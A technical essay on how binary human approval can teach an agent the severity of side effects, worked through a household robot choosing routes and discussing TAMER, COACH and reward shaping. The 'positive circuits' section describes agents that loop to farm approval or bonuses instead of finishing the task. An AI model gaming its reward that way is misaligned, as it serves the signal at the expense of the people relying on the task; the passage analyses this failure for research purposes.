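# Reading binary human approval as reward, advantage or policy feedback when learning side-effect penalties

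## What does an agent need to learn from a thumbs-down about a side effect?

A negative side effect is damage that an automated system does to its surroundings while doing a job whose description didn't mention that damage. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. The paper also describes a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians because it does not slow down for puddles. Driving fast through a puddle is optimal if only travel time counts.

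Designers cannot foresee every side effect. Some damage depends on the particular house or street, and some counts as damage only to some people. One line of research therefore has the agent learn about side effects after deployment, from the people around it. Binary approval is among the easiest kinds of feedback to give, because a human trainer only has to watch what the agent does or proposes to do and give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. A numerical penalty would tell the agent more, but Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, think it is often unrealistic to expect people to put an exact penalty on an arbitrary action in an arbitrary situation.

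The agent needs to learn that its action does damage in this situation, and how bad that damage is. Severity matters because avoiding damage usually means giving something up, such as time or quality of work. A thumbs-down conveys fairly well that the action does damage, but it conveys the severity poorly. How poorly depends on how the agent interprets the feedback, and researchers have built learning algorithms that treat it as reward, advantage or policy feedback.

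### A robot with three routes

Suppose a household robot has to bring a cup from the kitchen to the living room. One short route leads past a vase, which the robot will knock over and break. Another, equally short, crosses a rug and leaves it dirty. The third is a detour through the hallway that harms nothing. Each step carries a penalty of 1. To the trainer, breaking the vase is as bad as 20 extra steps, and dirtying the rug is as bad as 5 in total over the three steps that cross it.

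| Route | Steps | Harm | Value by the task reward alone | Value to the trainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 4 | 20 | −4 | −24 |
| Rug | 4, of which 3 on the rug | 5 in total | −4 | −9 |
| Detour | 7 | 0 | −7 | −7 |

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning from numerical rewards, has a standard vocabulary for such problems. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto divide time into steps. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (where in the house the robot stands and what is around it) and selects an action (a move in some direction). One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. The problem is a Markov decision process if the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. A common reward for mazes is −1 per step, so the agent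 loses least by getting out fast. The robot's task reward, which its designers supplied for the assigned job, follows this pattern and has no term for vases or rugs.

A policy gives the probability that the agent picks each action in each state. The agent tries to find a policy that maximises the expected return, which in the simplest case is the sum of the rewards up to the end of the episode, here one delivery. Many problems add discounting, which multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for about 0.73 of its full value. The robot's problem has no discounting (γ = 1), so every value is measured in plain steps.

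Three more quantities come up constantly, and MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, define them in the usual way. The value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The advantage is the difference,

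A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

and it measures how much better or worse the action is than what the agent does on average in that state.

We can treat the choice of a route at the kitchen door as one action. Under the task reward alone, Q is then −4 for the vase route, −4 for the rug route and −7 for the detour. If the robot currently picks each route a third of the time, V at the door is −5, so each short route has an advantage of +1 and the detour has −2. If the robot then stops taking the detour and divides its deliveries between the short routes, V rises to −4, the advantage of each short route falls to 0 and that of the detour falls to −3. The advantages change because of how often the robot picks each route, even though the route lengths and Q values stay the same.

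A robot that maximises its task reward will develop these habits. It has no reason to prefer the rug to the vase, and it never takes the detour the trainer wants.

### Severity and the penalty function

Saisubramanian and colleagues define a side effect by the probability that damage occurs when the agent follows a given sequence of states and actions in a given environment. A separate penalty function assigns the damage a number that depends on both the user's tolerance and the environment, so the same stained rug can carry a large penalty in one household and almost none in another. For learning from feedback, they consider only damage that appears immediately after the action that caused it. The penalty function then only has to assign a penalty to each action in each state, and the agent tries to learn these penalties.

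Severity is how bad the side effect is to the person. The 2020 overview by Saisubramanian and colleagues describes a range from mild effects that people can largely ignore to failures so dangerous that the operator must withdraw the system. It also separates severity from other properties, such as whether anyone can undo the damage. For example, a broken vase may be impossible to restore, but its owner may not have liked it much. The range from the overview is too coarse for an agent that has to make decisions. A more useful measure is the number of extra steps the person would accept in the task to avoid the side effect, which gives the vase a severity of 20 steps and the rug a severity of 5.

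The simplest way to join a learned penalty to the task reward is to add them. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, have their agent optimise

R(s, a) = θ₁ · R_T(s, a) + θ₂ · R_N(s, a),

where R_T is the task reward, R_N is the learned penalty (a negative number when the sum is a reward) and the weights θ₁ and θ₂ say how much each objective counts. Put both weights at 1 and give the robot the correct penalties, and its sums come out as −24, −9 and −7, the same as the trainer's. It takes the detour.

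The detour is worth taking when θ₂ times the harm exceeds θ₁ times the extra steps. The robot's detour adds only 3 steps, so with equal weights any penalty above 3 on each short route produces the right behaviour. The exact severity matters when the house changes. If new furniture lengthened the detour from 7 steps to 12, the trainer would still rather wait than lose the vase (−12 against −24), but would now prefer a dirty rug (−9) to the wait. A robot that had learned a penalty of 10 for both kinds of damage would take the detour to spare the rug. A penalty of 2 for each is too low even in the original house, because the short routes then score −6 and the robot never takes the 7-step detour, which scores −7. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a robot is pushing a box and the owner may prefer some dirt on the rug if avoiding it makes the job take ten times as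 long.

The same trade-off appears with agents built on large language models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports an experiment in which such agents could grant favours to a requester, some of which harmed an absent team. An explicit penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among the favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the requesters' success fell by the same 7 percentage points. Whether the penalty was worthwhile depends on how bad the harm was compared with the lost help, which these percentages don't measure.

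### Steps and cleaning bills

The example so far gives the harm in steps, but a real owner does not think of a rug that way. The task reward measures time, while the harm is a cleaning bill, annoyance, or the loss of an heirloom. Saisubramanian and colleagues name as one of the field's difficulties that how far the agent should depart from its best plan depends on the user's tolerance, and is hard to work out when the task and the side effect are measured in different units.

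The weights in the sum set the exchange rate between harm and moves. Suppose the robot has learned harms of 20 and 5 in some unit of annoyance, and its designers set θ₁ to 1 and θ₂ to 0.1. Its sums are −6 for the vase route, −4.5 for the rug route and −7 for the detour, so it walks across the rug. It has the ratio of the two harms exactly right and still does the wrong thing, because its behaviour depends on the harm multiplied by the exchange rate. Anand and Saisubramanian set both weights to 1 in their experiments, with a penalty of 5 for a mild side effect and 10 for a severe one. In their simulated room with vases, each move has a penalty of 1, so in effect a mild side effect is worth 5 moves and a severe one 10. That is reasonable in a simulation meant to compare ways of asking for feedback, but in a real house somebody would have to find out the rate.

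One can also try to avoid needing a rate by ranking the two objectives instead of adding them, as Saisubramanian and colleagues do. The task comes first and side effects second, and the slack is the most task reward the agent may give up to reduce side effects. To find the smallest slack that allows a harmless plan, their algorithm solves the task once with all actions and once without those that cause side effects, then takes the difference. For the robot, this is 7 − 4 = 3 steps. Slack is in the same unit as the task, so nobody has to decide how many steps a stain is worth.

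I doubt that

An agent with a slack of 3 steps will take a detour to save the vase, but it will also take one to keep a single crumb off the rug, because it uses the whole allowance however little harm that prevents. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a poor trade, and they let the user set the slack when the computed value is more than the user will tolerate. But to set it, the user has to decide how many steps avoiding the harm is worth, which means specifying the harm's severity.

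### One thumb, three readings

A trainer with only two buttons cannot pass this number on directly. What the agent can infer about it depends on what made the trainer press one button and not the other. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, set out three possibilities with a formula for each, on the grounds that a trainer might use any of them and the agent does not know in advance which. Writing f for the feedback:

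- On the reward reading, f = R(s, a): the thumb is a number that the agent receives for that action, of the same kind as the −1 it receives for a step.
- On the advantage reading, f = A(s, a): the thumb says whether the action was better or worse than what the agent currently tends to do, which is the assumption behind the algorithm COACH.
- On the optimal-action reading, f = 1 if the action is the one the trainer's intended policy would choose and f = 0 if it is not, and the algorithm Advise treats each thumb as noisy evidence of this kind.

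TAMER, the best-known algorithm in the area, learns to predict the trainer's feedback and picks the action with the highest prediction. Papers classify it differently, so an algorithm's formula is a safer guide than the name of its category. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes TAMER as learning a human reward function and Advise as learning from policy labels. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) instead puts Advise under reward and TAMER under value.

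In the formulas for reward and advantage, f can be a number of any size, so a trainer who could report its exact value would also convey something about severity, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down preserves at most its sign. The optimal-action formula has only two values, so a trainer who follows it gives the same answer whether the action was slightly worse than the best one or disastrous.

Now let the robot announce the vase route one morning and the rug route the next, and let the trainer give a thumbs-down both times. All three readings can account for this. A trainer who hands out rewards may object to the damage on either route. One who compares the robot with its present habits will object to both if the robot nearly always takes the detour, since −24 and −9 are both worse than −7. And one who has the best route in mind will object to anything except the detour. With a thumbs-down stored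 as −1, the robot's record of the two mornings is:

- at the kitchen door, vase route: −1
- at the kitchen door, rug route: −1

The trainer considers one of these routes 15 steps worse than the other, but both have the same thumbs-down in the record. Penalties of 20 for the vase and 5 for the rug fit both entries, as do 5 for the vase and 20 for the rug, or 8 for each. With any of these pairs, the robot takes the detour and the trainer has no reason to object. But if someone blocks the hallway, the first pair sends the robot across the rug, the second sends it into the vase, and the third gives it no reason to prefer either route.

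## How severe is the side effect if the thumbs-down is an immediate reward?

If the thumbs-down is a reward, the −1 in the robot's record is an amount the agent can do arithmetic with. A standard reinforcement learner adds it to the other rewards it collects on the way to the goal. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) uses only the feedback it predicts for the next action, without summing over time. These two treatments give the vase and the rug different severities, and the trainer doesn't set the severity in either case.

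### Adding up the thumbs

Suppose the trainer follows the robot through the house and gives a thumbs-down at every step that does damage. The vase route gets one thumbs-down because the vase breaks in one step. The rug route gets three, one for each step on the rug. The learner counts each thumbs-down as −1, multiplies it by a weight w that the designer chooses, and adds the result to the task reward of −1 per step. The total reward is then −4 − w for the vase route, −4 − 3w for the rug route and −7 for the detour.

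| Weight w | Vase | Rug | Detour | Route the robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 7 | Vase |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 7 | Vase |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 7 | Detour |
| 20 | 24 | 64 | 7 | Detour |
| Trainer's own costs | 24 | 9 | 7 | Detour |

At w = 2 the robot breaks the vase. It treats dirtying the rug as three times as bad as breaking the vase, although the trainer considers it only a quarter as bad. A weight above 3 sends the robot through the hallway but leaves the ratio wrong. Setting w = 20 gives the vase its true severity but gives the rug a severity of 60 instead of 5. Setting w = 5/3 gives the rug its true severity, but the robot then breaks the vase because that route costs only about 5.7. If the hallway is blocked, the robot breaks the vase at every positive weight. In the house with the 12-step detour, where the trainer would prefer a dirty rug, no positive weight gets the robot to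 cross the rug.

So the vase's severity is whatever weight the designer picked, and the rug's severity is that weight times the number of thumbs-downs it gets. That number depends partly on the robot's software. If the controller made two decisions where it used to make one, with half the step penalty for each, the rug would get six thumbs-downs instead of three, and the vase would still get one. The number also depends on the trainer's habits, since someone who presses once for the whole crossing makes the rug as bad as the vase.

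A trainer can convey severity by pressing repeatedly, unless the interface allows only one thumb per action. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) mapped two keys to +1 and −1 and told participants that the rate of feedback determined its strength. At w = 1, the robot's trainer could express the severity of each side effect by pressing 20 times as the vase breaks and five times during the rug crossing.

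### How TAMER uses the feedback

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) builds TAMER on the premise that an attentive person's feedback already takes the future into account. A person who sees the robot heading for the vase can foresee the crash and object at once. By contrast, a chess program rewarded only at the end of the game has to work out which of its moves earned the reward. Knox and Stone therefore treat feedback as a direct label on what the agent has just done, and the agent learns from it by supervised learning, which means fitting a function to labelled examples.

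The function H(s, a) stands for the feedback the trainer would give to action a in state s, and the agent's estimate of it is Ĥ(s, a). At every time step, the agent does the following:

1. It collects any feedback h that has come in since the previous step. If there is none, it leaves its model alone, because the trainer may have looked away or may already be satisfied.
2. If there is feedback, it computes the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), for the action it took and shifts the model by a fraction of that error.
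3. It observes the new state, predicts the feedback for each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction.

People need time to react, so in fast tasks the feedback may refer to an action several steps back. The designer then assumes a probability distribution f for the delay and divides the credit accordingly. A time step that began t₁ seconds before the feedback and ended t₀ seconds before it receives the share

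c = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from t₀ to t₁,

which is the probability that the trainer meant that step. The shares add up to 1. One of the test tasks was Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has the momentum to climb one of them. Knox and Stone assumed delays spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds there. Steps lasted about 0.15 seconds, so a step that lies wholly inside this window gets about 38% of the credit. In Tetris, with less than one action per second, trainers could label single actions and the agent did not need to divide anything.

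Nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task did not know how to program. The Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. Other methods eventually clear hundreds of thousands of lines, but they learn nothing in their first 500 games.

A greedy TAMER agent only needs a model that ranks actions in the trainer's order to choose well. Knox and Stone state the condition as Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) exactly when H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂). The size of the gap between the two values doesn't matter. If the actions are again whole routes and the model fits the trainer's thumbs exactly, then at the kitchen door it predicts −1 for the vase, −1 for the rug and 0 for the detour, or +1 if the trainer has approved of the detour. The robot takes the detour without a designer having to find a weight. If the hallway is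 blocked, the vase and the rug are tied at −1.

Small differences in the model would usually break the tie, for reasons unrelated to severity. In one of their later experiments, Knox and Stone corrected the model by a fifth of its error at each update. If the robot keeps a separate entry for each route, starting at 0, its prediction is −0.2 after one thumbs-down, −0.36 after two and about −0.49 after three. A robot that had crossed the rug three times and broken one vase would rate crossing the rug as worse, so it would break another vase.

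TAMER also leaves out the task reward, so the length of the detour does not affect the robot's choice. When new furniture stretches the detour to 12 steps, the robot keeps taking it until the trainer starts to object. The trainer has more work if the robot chooses single steps instead of whole routes. A thumbs-down that arrives as the vase breaks only teaches the robot to turn aside at the last moment. To get it to leave the kitchen by the right door, the trainer has to object at the door. Knox and Stone, in their work on discounting, describe this as having to micromanage the agent.

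Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, extended the method to agents that work from raw images. The earlier models were linear functions of designer-supplied features, while Deep TAMER uses a deep neural network. Feedback is too scarce to train such a network from scratch, so they first trained its image-processing half on screens from random play, as an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images. Only the remaining layers learn from the trainer's feedback. The agent also stores each piece of feedback with the actions it may refer to, those taken 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier, and keeps training on samples from this store.

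With 15 minutes of human feedback, Deep TAMER trained an agent to play the Atari game Bowling better than humans. Several deep reinforcement learning methods had reached only 35 to 70 of 270 possible points after days of training. A household robot with such a network might recognise from its camera a kind of vase it had never seen. But training minimises the squared difference between the network's prediction Ĥ(s, a) and the human's label h, so if every accident is labelled −1, the network learns to predict −1 for both the vase and the rug.

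### Positive circuits

Trainers also press thumbs-up, and a learner that adds up approval may earn more reward by collecting it than by finishing the job. Suppose the robot's trainer approves each step through the hallway towards the living room and ignores any step back. At w = 4, a step forward earns 4 − 1 = 3 and a step back earns −1. The robot gains 2 each time it goes forward and back, so without discounting its best plan is to pace the hallway forever instead of delivering the cup.

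Knox and Stone use the term "positive circuit" for a repeatable loop whose total feedback is positive. The general problem predates their work. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, describe an agent built by Randløv and Alstrøm that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. A seemingly reasonable bonus led it to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus repeatedly. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns of the same problem in reward functions generated by a language model, since bonuses at every step can favour longer trajectories or a delayed finish.

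Discounting makes the total finite, but it can still be too large. At γ = 0.99, a loop with an average feedback of 0.5 per step has a discounted return of about 50, which may exceed the return of any route to the goal.

Loops like this are common because people give mostly positive feedback. Knox and Stone reexamined two earlier TAMER studies and found that 45 of the 46 trainers had given more positive than negative feedback in total, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the trainers had been training Tetris agents that could not clear even ten lines a game.

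To see what this does to a learner that sums feedback, Knox and Stone took the feedback models of the 19 Mountain Car trainers and used each as a reward function. Without discounting, all 19 led to the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. However, the trainers had taught TAMER agents, which respond only to immediate feedback, and might have trained another kind of learner differently. Knox and Stone therefore also analysed 42 people who each trained an agent live to navigate a 30-cell grid, with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Agents reached the goal less often as the discount factor rose. Of the 42 resulting reward models, 35 (83.3%) contained at least one positive circuit. Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* gives 66.7% for what appears to be the same experiment. In the longer article, 66.7% is the share of trainers whose feedback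 was mostly positive, so the two figures may have been mixed up.

The trainers adapted to some extent. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most of them gave more negative than positive feedback, and a trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key had any real effect. The number of thumbs-downs is therefore an even less useful measure of severity, because it partly reflects how hard it was to get the agent to respond.

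An agent with γ = 0, as in TAMER, avoids positive circuits because it considers only the next piece of feedback. Another remedy is to make the task continuing, so that an agent that reaches the goal returns to the start and can keep collecting feedback. When Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment in this form, performance was similar at all discount factors below 1.

Looking ahead also helped agents adapt to change, which matters for a robot in a changing house. Knox and Stone blocked the best path after training and tested the agents that had learned the task. Nine of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 still found the goal, while no agent with a factor below 0.9 did. These agents could re-evaluate the whole grid about 40 times per step. In a further study with an algorithm that concentrated on nearby states, as many algorithms for larger problems do, performance fell sharply. Knox and Stone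 recommend the short-sighted approach for current applications.

A side-effect learner could discard the thumbs-up. Knox and Stone consider making all feedback negative but reject the idea, because the designer would have to know in advance that every way of ending the task is a success. That objection is weaker for the delivery robot, whose task reward can already define what counts as a delivery. Without the thumbs-up, the robot can't keep collecting approval in the hallway, but its costs are again 4 + w and 4 + 3w.

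### Feedback alongside a task reward

The discounting studies used human feedback as the only reward. A delivery robot has to combine it with a task reward, and how it does so affects both the learning and the implied severity. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, compared eight ways of doing this in Mountain Car. They used two finished feedback models, one from the best of the 19 trainers and one from a trainer near the middle, and passed each to a learner that then practised for 500 episodes with the task reward. These three methods bear most directly on side effects:

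- Adding w · Ĥ(s, a) to the reward, as the summing robot does, improved on the task reward alone with both models.
- Adding w · Ĥ(s, a) to the action value Q(s, a) only at the moment of choice gave the highest total reward over the 500 episodes.
- Converting Ĥ into a bonus that depends only on states, in a form meant to leave the best policy unchanged, had the least influence overall.

In that comparison, the human had finished giving feedback before the reinforcement learning began. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011) let the two overlap. Two of them trained agents for 10 episodes, starting after the agents had practised for 0, 20 or 60 episodes, and the agents then continued alone up to episode 500. When the prediction influenced only the choice of action (action biasing), performance improved quickly and stayed good, at roughly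 100 steps per episode. When the agents added the prediction to the reward, performance improved at first, then collapsed within 50 episodes after training ended and took about another 100 episodes to recover.

This happens because the learner estimates the value of one state partly from its estimate for the next, so anything in the reward gradually spreads back to earlier states. If the learner adds feedback to the reward, it in effect learns Q = Q_R + Q_Ĥ, where Q_R sums the task reward still to come and Q_Ĥ sums the feedback still to come. Action biasing sets the discount factor to 0 only for the feedback, which leaves Q_R + Ĥ. Knox and colleagues take the collapse as evidence that feedback should not spread through the values the way the task reward does. The evidence comes from one simple task and two expert trainers, but it agrees with the discounting studies.

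Action biasing also removes the effect of exposure if the robot chooses between whole routes. The scores at the kitchen door are −4 − w for the vase, −4 − w for the rug and −7 for the detour. Plain TAMER ignores the extra steps, but here the robot counts them and takes the detour when w is above 3. If the trainer has also given the detour a thumbs-up, its score is −7 + w and the robot takes it when w is above 1.5. In both cases the vase and the rug are equally bad, and how far the robot will go to avoid them depends on the designer's choice of w.

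A more basic difficulty in using these methods for side effects is that the influence of the human feedback is meant to fade. Knox and colleagues required this so that the agent would end up with the policy that is best by the task reward. They call the task reward flawless by definition, because it determines which behaviour is optimal, and regard human feedback as rich but flawed. In the 2010 comparison, the feedback's weight in both of the successful methods listed above shrank by 2% after every episode.

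Suppose the robot adds the feedback to its reward with a decaying weight w that starts at 20, the correct value for the vase. After 94 deliveries, w has fallen just below 3 and the total penalty for the vase route is slightly less than 7, so the robot goes back to breaking vases. The 2011 version ties the weight to how recently the trainer has given feedback in similar states. If the trainer stops commenting because the robot is behaving well, the weight decays until the robot breaks another vase.

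### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Researchers call extra reward that speeds up learning reward shaping, and much of their effort has gone into making sure that it does not alter the best policy. The standard method goes back to Ng and colleagues in 1999. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and a move from state s to state s′ earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

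According to Behboudian and colleagues, the best achievable value of an action becomes its old value minus Φ(s). Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the ranking of the actions does not change.

Suppose we try to protect the vase with a potential Φ that is −20 in every state where the vase lies broken and 0 everywhere else, including the end of the delivery. With γ = 1, the step that breaks the vase earns an extra −20 − 0 = −20, and the final step, from a potential of −20 to 0, earns an extra 0 − (−20) = +20. This cancels the penalty, so the vase route is worth −4 again. Any other choice of potentials gives the same result, because the extra rewards along a complete route add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, and all three routes have the same start and end potentials. Keeping the potential at −20 after a delivery with a broken vase would make the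 penalty last and the robot take the detour, but the shaping would no longer preserve the task reward's best policy.

Potentials over state-action pairs do not help either. Behboudian and colleagues note that the agent must then add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses an action, which again restores the original ranking. According to *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019), Ng and colleagues showed that shaping is guaranteed in general to preserve the best policy if and only if it has the potential form. A penalty that makes the robot prefer the 7-step detour to a 4-step route changes the best policy, so it cannot have this form.

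Later methods also aim to keep the best policy unchanged, but they accept any advice a person gives. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning a changing potential from arbitrary advice. Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the proof and showed that the advice could permanently change the best policy. When they corrected the method, good advice no longer sped up learning. Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping, pushes the agent towards the advice at first, then gradually reduces the push to zero. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) lists it among three recent general-purpose methods for keeping the best policy intact.

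Behboudian and colleagues consider it a success when their agent finds the best policy despite misleading advice. Judged by the delivery robot's task reward, a warning about the vase is misleading, because following it adds three steps and earns no extra reward. These methods suit a trainer who knows a faster way to a goal that the reward already describes. But a trainer who objects to a broken vase is adding to the goal, so the penalty has to stay in the robot's objective at a weight that does not fade, and someone has to choose that weight.

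## How severe is it if the thumbs-down compares the action with the agent's current behaviour?

On the advantage reading, the trainer compares what the robot has just done with what it usually does, so a robot that dirties the rug can earn a thumbs-up. Suppose that early in training it takes the vase route with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. By the trainer's values, its average delivery is worth

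V = 0.8 × (−24) + 0.1 × (−9) + 0.1 × (−7) = −20.8.

Crossing the rug is worth −9, which is 11.8 better than the robot's average, so the trainer approves. Later, the robot has stopped taking the vase route and takes the detour nine times out of ten. Its average is now −7.2, so the same crossing is 1.8 worse than average and the trainer disapproves.

| Route | Value to the trainer | Advantage, early robot | Advantage, later robot |
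|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | −24 | −3.2 | −16.8 |
| Rug | −9 | +11.8 | −1.8 |
| Detour | −7 | +13.8 | +0.2 |

The trainer dislikes a dirty rug equally in both cases. MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for this kind of feedback after an experiment with a virtual dog suggested that people give it. An unrelated method based on corrective advice is also called COACH.

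The size of an advantage is a poor measure of severity. The harm from breaking the vase stays at 20, but the advantage of breaking it goes from −3.2 to −16.8 as the robot improves. If the robot broke the vase in 99 deliveries out of 100 and split the rest between the other routes, the advantage would be only −0.16. If it broke the vase every time, the advantage would be 0, and a trainer who followed the formula exactly would have no reason to disapprove.

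The differences between advantages are much more useful. In both columns the rug is 15 better than the vase, and the detour is 2 better than the rug. The robot knows that the detour takes 3 extra steps, so it could work out a harm of 3 + 2 = 5 for the rug and 5 + 15 = 20 for the vase. A trainer who reported exact advantages would therefore reveal both severities, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down gives the robot only the sign of each advantage.

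### The COACH update

COACH adjusts a policy directly. The policy π has parameters θ, and its performance ρ is the expected return from the start. To improve the policy, the agent moves θ a little in the direction in which ρ rises fastest. MacGlashan and colleagues take that direction from a result that Sutton and colleagues published in 1999:

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a),

where d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s, with later visits discounted if the problem has discounting. The formula favours changes that make high-value actions more likely.

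The agent doesn't have to compute these sums, because simply by acting it samples states and actions. It samples its favourite actions more often, though, so it divides by π(s, a) to compensate. After each action the update is

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where α is the learning rate and f is a signal that meets the condition

E[f] = Q(s, a) − v(s).

The average signal for an action must equal its value minus a term v(s), which can be anything that does not depend on the action. This term drops out because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0, and the sum is still 0 when each change is multiplied by v(s). If v(s) is the state's value V(s), the required signal is the advantage.

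An ordinary actor-critic algorithm has a policy (the actor) and a learned estimate of state values (the critic). The critic supplies the signal r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is how much better a step went than expected. COACH replaces the critic with the trainer's feedback. If the feedback meets the condition, the algorithm converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. However, Shah and colleagues found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even with advantage feedback.

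Because v(s) can be chosen freely, COACH tolerates trainers whose feedback is too positive. If a trainer adds 10 to the exact advantage of every route, the average update doesn't change. A learner that sums feedback, however, could keep collecting the extra 10 by going round in circles.

In a softmax policy, each route has a preference θ and is chosen with probability proportional to e^θ. If the early robot crosses the rug and gets +1, the rug's preference rises by 0.9α, the vase's falls by 0.8α and the detour's falls by 0.1α. With α = 1, a large value chosen for illustration, the vase's probability falls from 0.80 to about 0.52, while the rug's rises from 0.10 to 0.35 and the detour's from 0.10 to 0.13.

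### What a bare thumb leaves out

The condition implies that the average feedback on two actions in the same state must differ by exactly as much as their values do. For the robot, the gap must be 15 between vase and rug and 2 between rug and detour. A consistent trainer gives the early robot −1 for the vase and +1 for both the rug and the detour, so the gaps are 2 and 0. The trainer gives the later robot −1 for both the vase and the rug and +1 for the detour, so the gaps are 0 and 2.

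No choice of v(s) can fix this, because v(s) shifts all three routes equally. Changing the learning rate doesn't help either, because it multiplies both gaps by the same factor, and the gap that is zero stays zero.

An inconsistent trainer could in principle do better, because the condition concerns average feedback. If the probability of a thumbs-up were 0.5 + A/40, the average thumb would be A/20, which is the advantage on a smaller scale. But anyone in the house is unlikely to behave this way, since they would have to approve of the later robot's rug crossings about 45% of the time and of its detours about 50% of the time.

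Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) replace COACH's simpler policy with a neural network in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* and call the result Deep COACH. Their feedback can be only −1, 0 or 1, with 0 for silence, and they point out that it therefore only indicates the direction in which to follow the gradient. How far the policy moves depends on the learning rate and the current probabilities. If the vase and the rug are equally likely, a thumbs-down on either lowers its probability by the same amount.

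The direction of the thumb can still be enough to teach the right behaviour. For any mixture of routes, the rug's advantage is 15 times the probability of the vase minus 2 times the probability of the detour. As long as this is positive, both the rug and the detour get a thumbs-up. If the probabilities of the rug and the detour rise together, the rug gets a thumbs-down only once the robot breaks the vase in fewer than one delivery in 16. From then on, only the detour gets approval, so the robot eventually learns to take the hallway, but only after a long period of learning to dirty the rug.

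Deep COACH worked with feedback this coarse. Its agents learned from raw Minecraft images to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. Training took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 pieces of feedback. The two trainers were authors of the paper, so the experiments show that the sign of the feedback can steer a policy, at least when experts give it. They don't test severity, because neither task had side effects.

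### Turning each thumb into an inequality

COACH uses a thumb once, to move the policy. An agent that also recorded its own probabilities at that moment could draw a conclusion about the harm. Let H_vase and H_rug be the two harms, which the robot does not know. When the later robot gets a thumbs-down for crossing the rug, the crossing must be worth less than its average delivery:

−4 − H_rug < 0.1 × (−4 − H_rug) + 0.9 × (−7).

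This simplifies to H_rug > 3, and 3 is the extra cost of the detour. A rug whose stain is worth 3.1 steps and an antique carpet whose stain is worth 3,000 would both get this thumbs-down. The same calculation for the other thumbs gives:

| Robot | Route | Thumb | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Vase | Down | H_vase > 1.5 + 0.5 × H_rug |
| Early | Rug | Up | H_rug < 0.33 + 0.89 × H_vase |
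| Early | Detour | Up | 0.8 × H_vase + 0.1 × H_rug > 2.7 |
| Later | Vase | Down | H_vase > 2.7 + 0.1 × H_rug |
| Later | Rug | Down | H_rug > 3 |
| Later | Detour | Up | H_rug > 3 |

The early thumbs-up for the rug is the most informative because it rules out the wrong pairs of harms that fitted two thumbs-downs. If the vase's harm were 5, the rug's would have to be below about 4.8, so it couldn't be 20. If the vase's were 8, the rug's would have to be below about 7.4, so it couldn't be 8. Together with H_rug > 3, the thumbs-up implies that breaking the vase is worse than dirtying the rug, which is the ranking the robot needs when someone blocks the hallway.

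The six inequalities still set no upper limit on either harm, since harms of 200 and 50 satisfy them just as well as 20 and 5. If new furniture stretches the detour to 12 steps, the robot cannot tell whether its owner has a rug harm of 50 and wants it to walk round, or a rug harm of 5 and wants it to cross the rug.

The advantage reading doesn't count the harm to the rug three times just because the crossing takes three steps. If the robot always goes straight on once it has stepped onto the rug, the value of being on the rug already includes the dirt it will leave on the rest of the crossing. The next step is no worse than expected, so its advantage is 0. A trainer who judges by advantage objects only to the step that commits the robot to the crossing.

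All of these inequalities depend on the trainer having the right probabilities in mind. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that exact advantage feedback would require the trainer to look inside the learner. In practice, the trainer estimates the policy from what the agent does.

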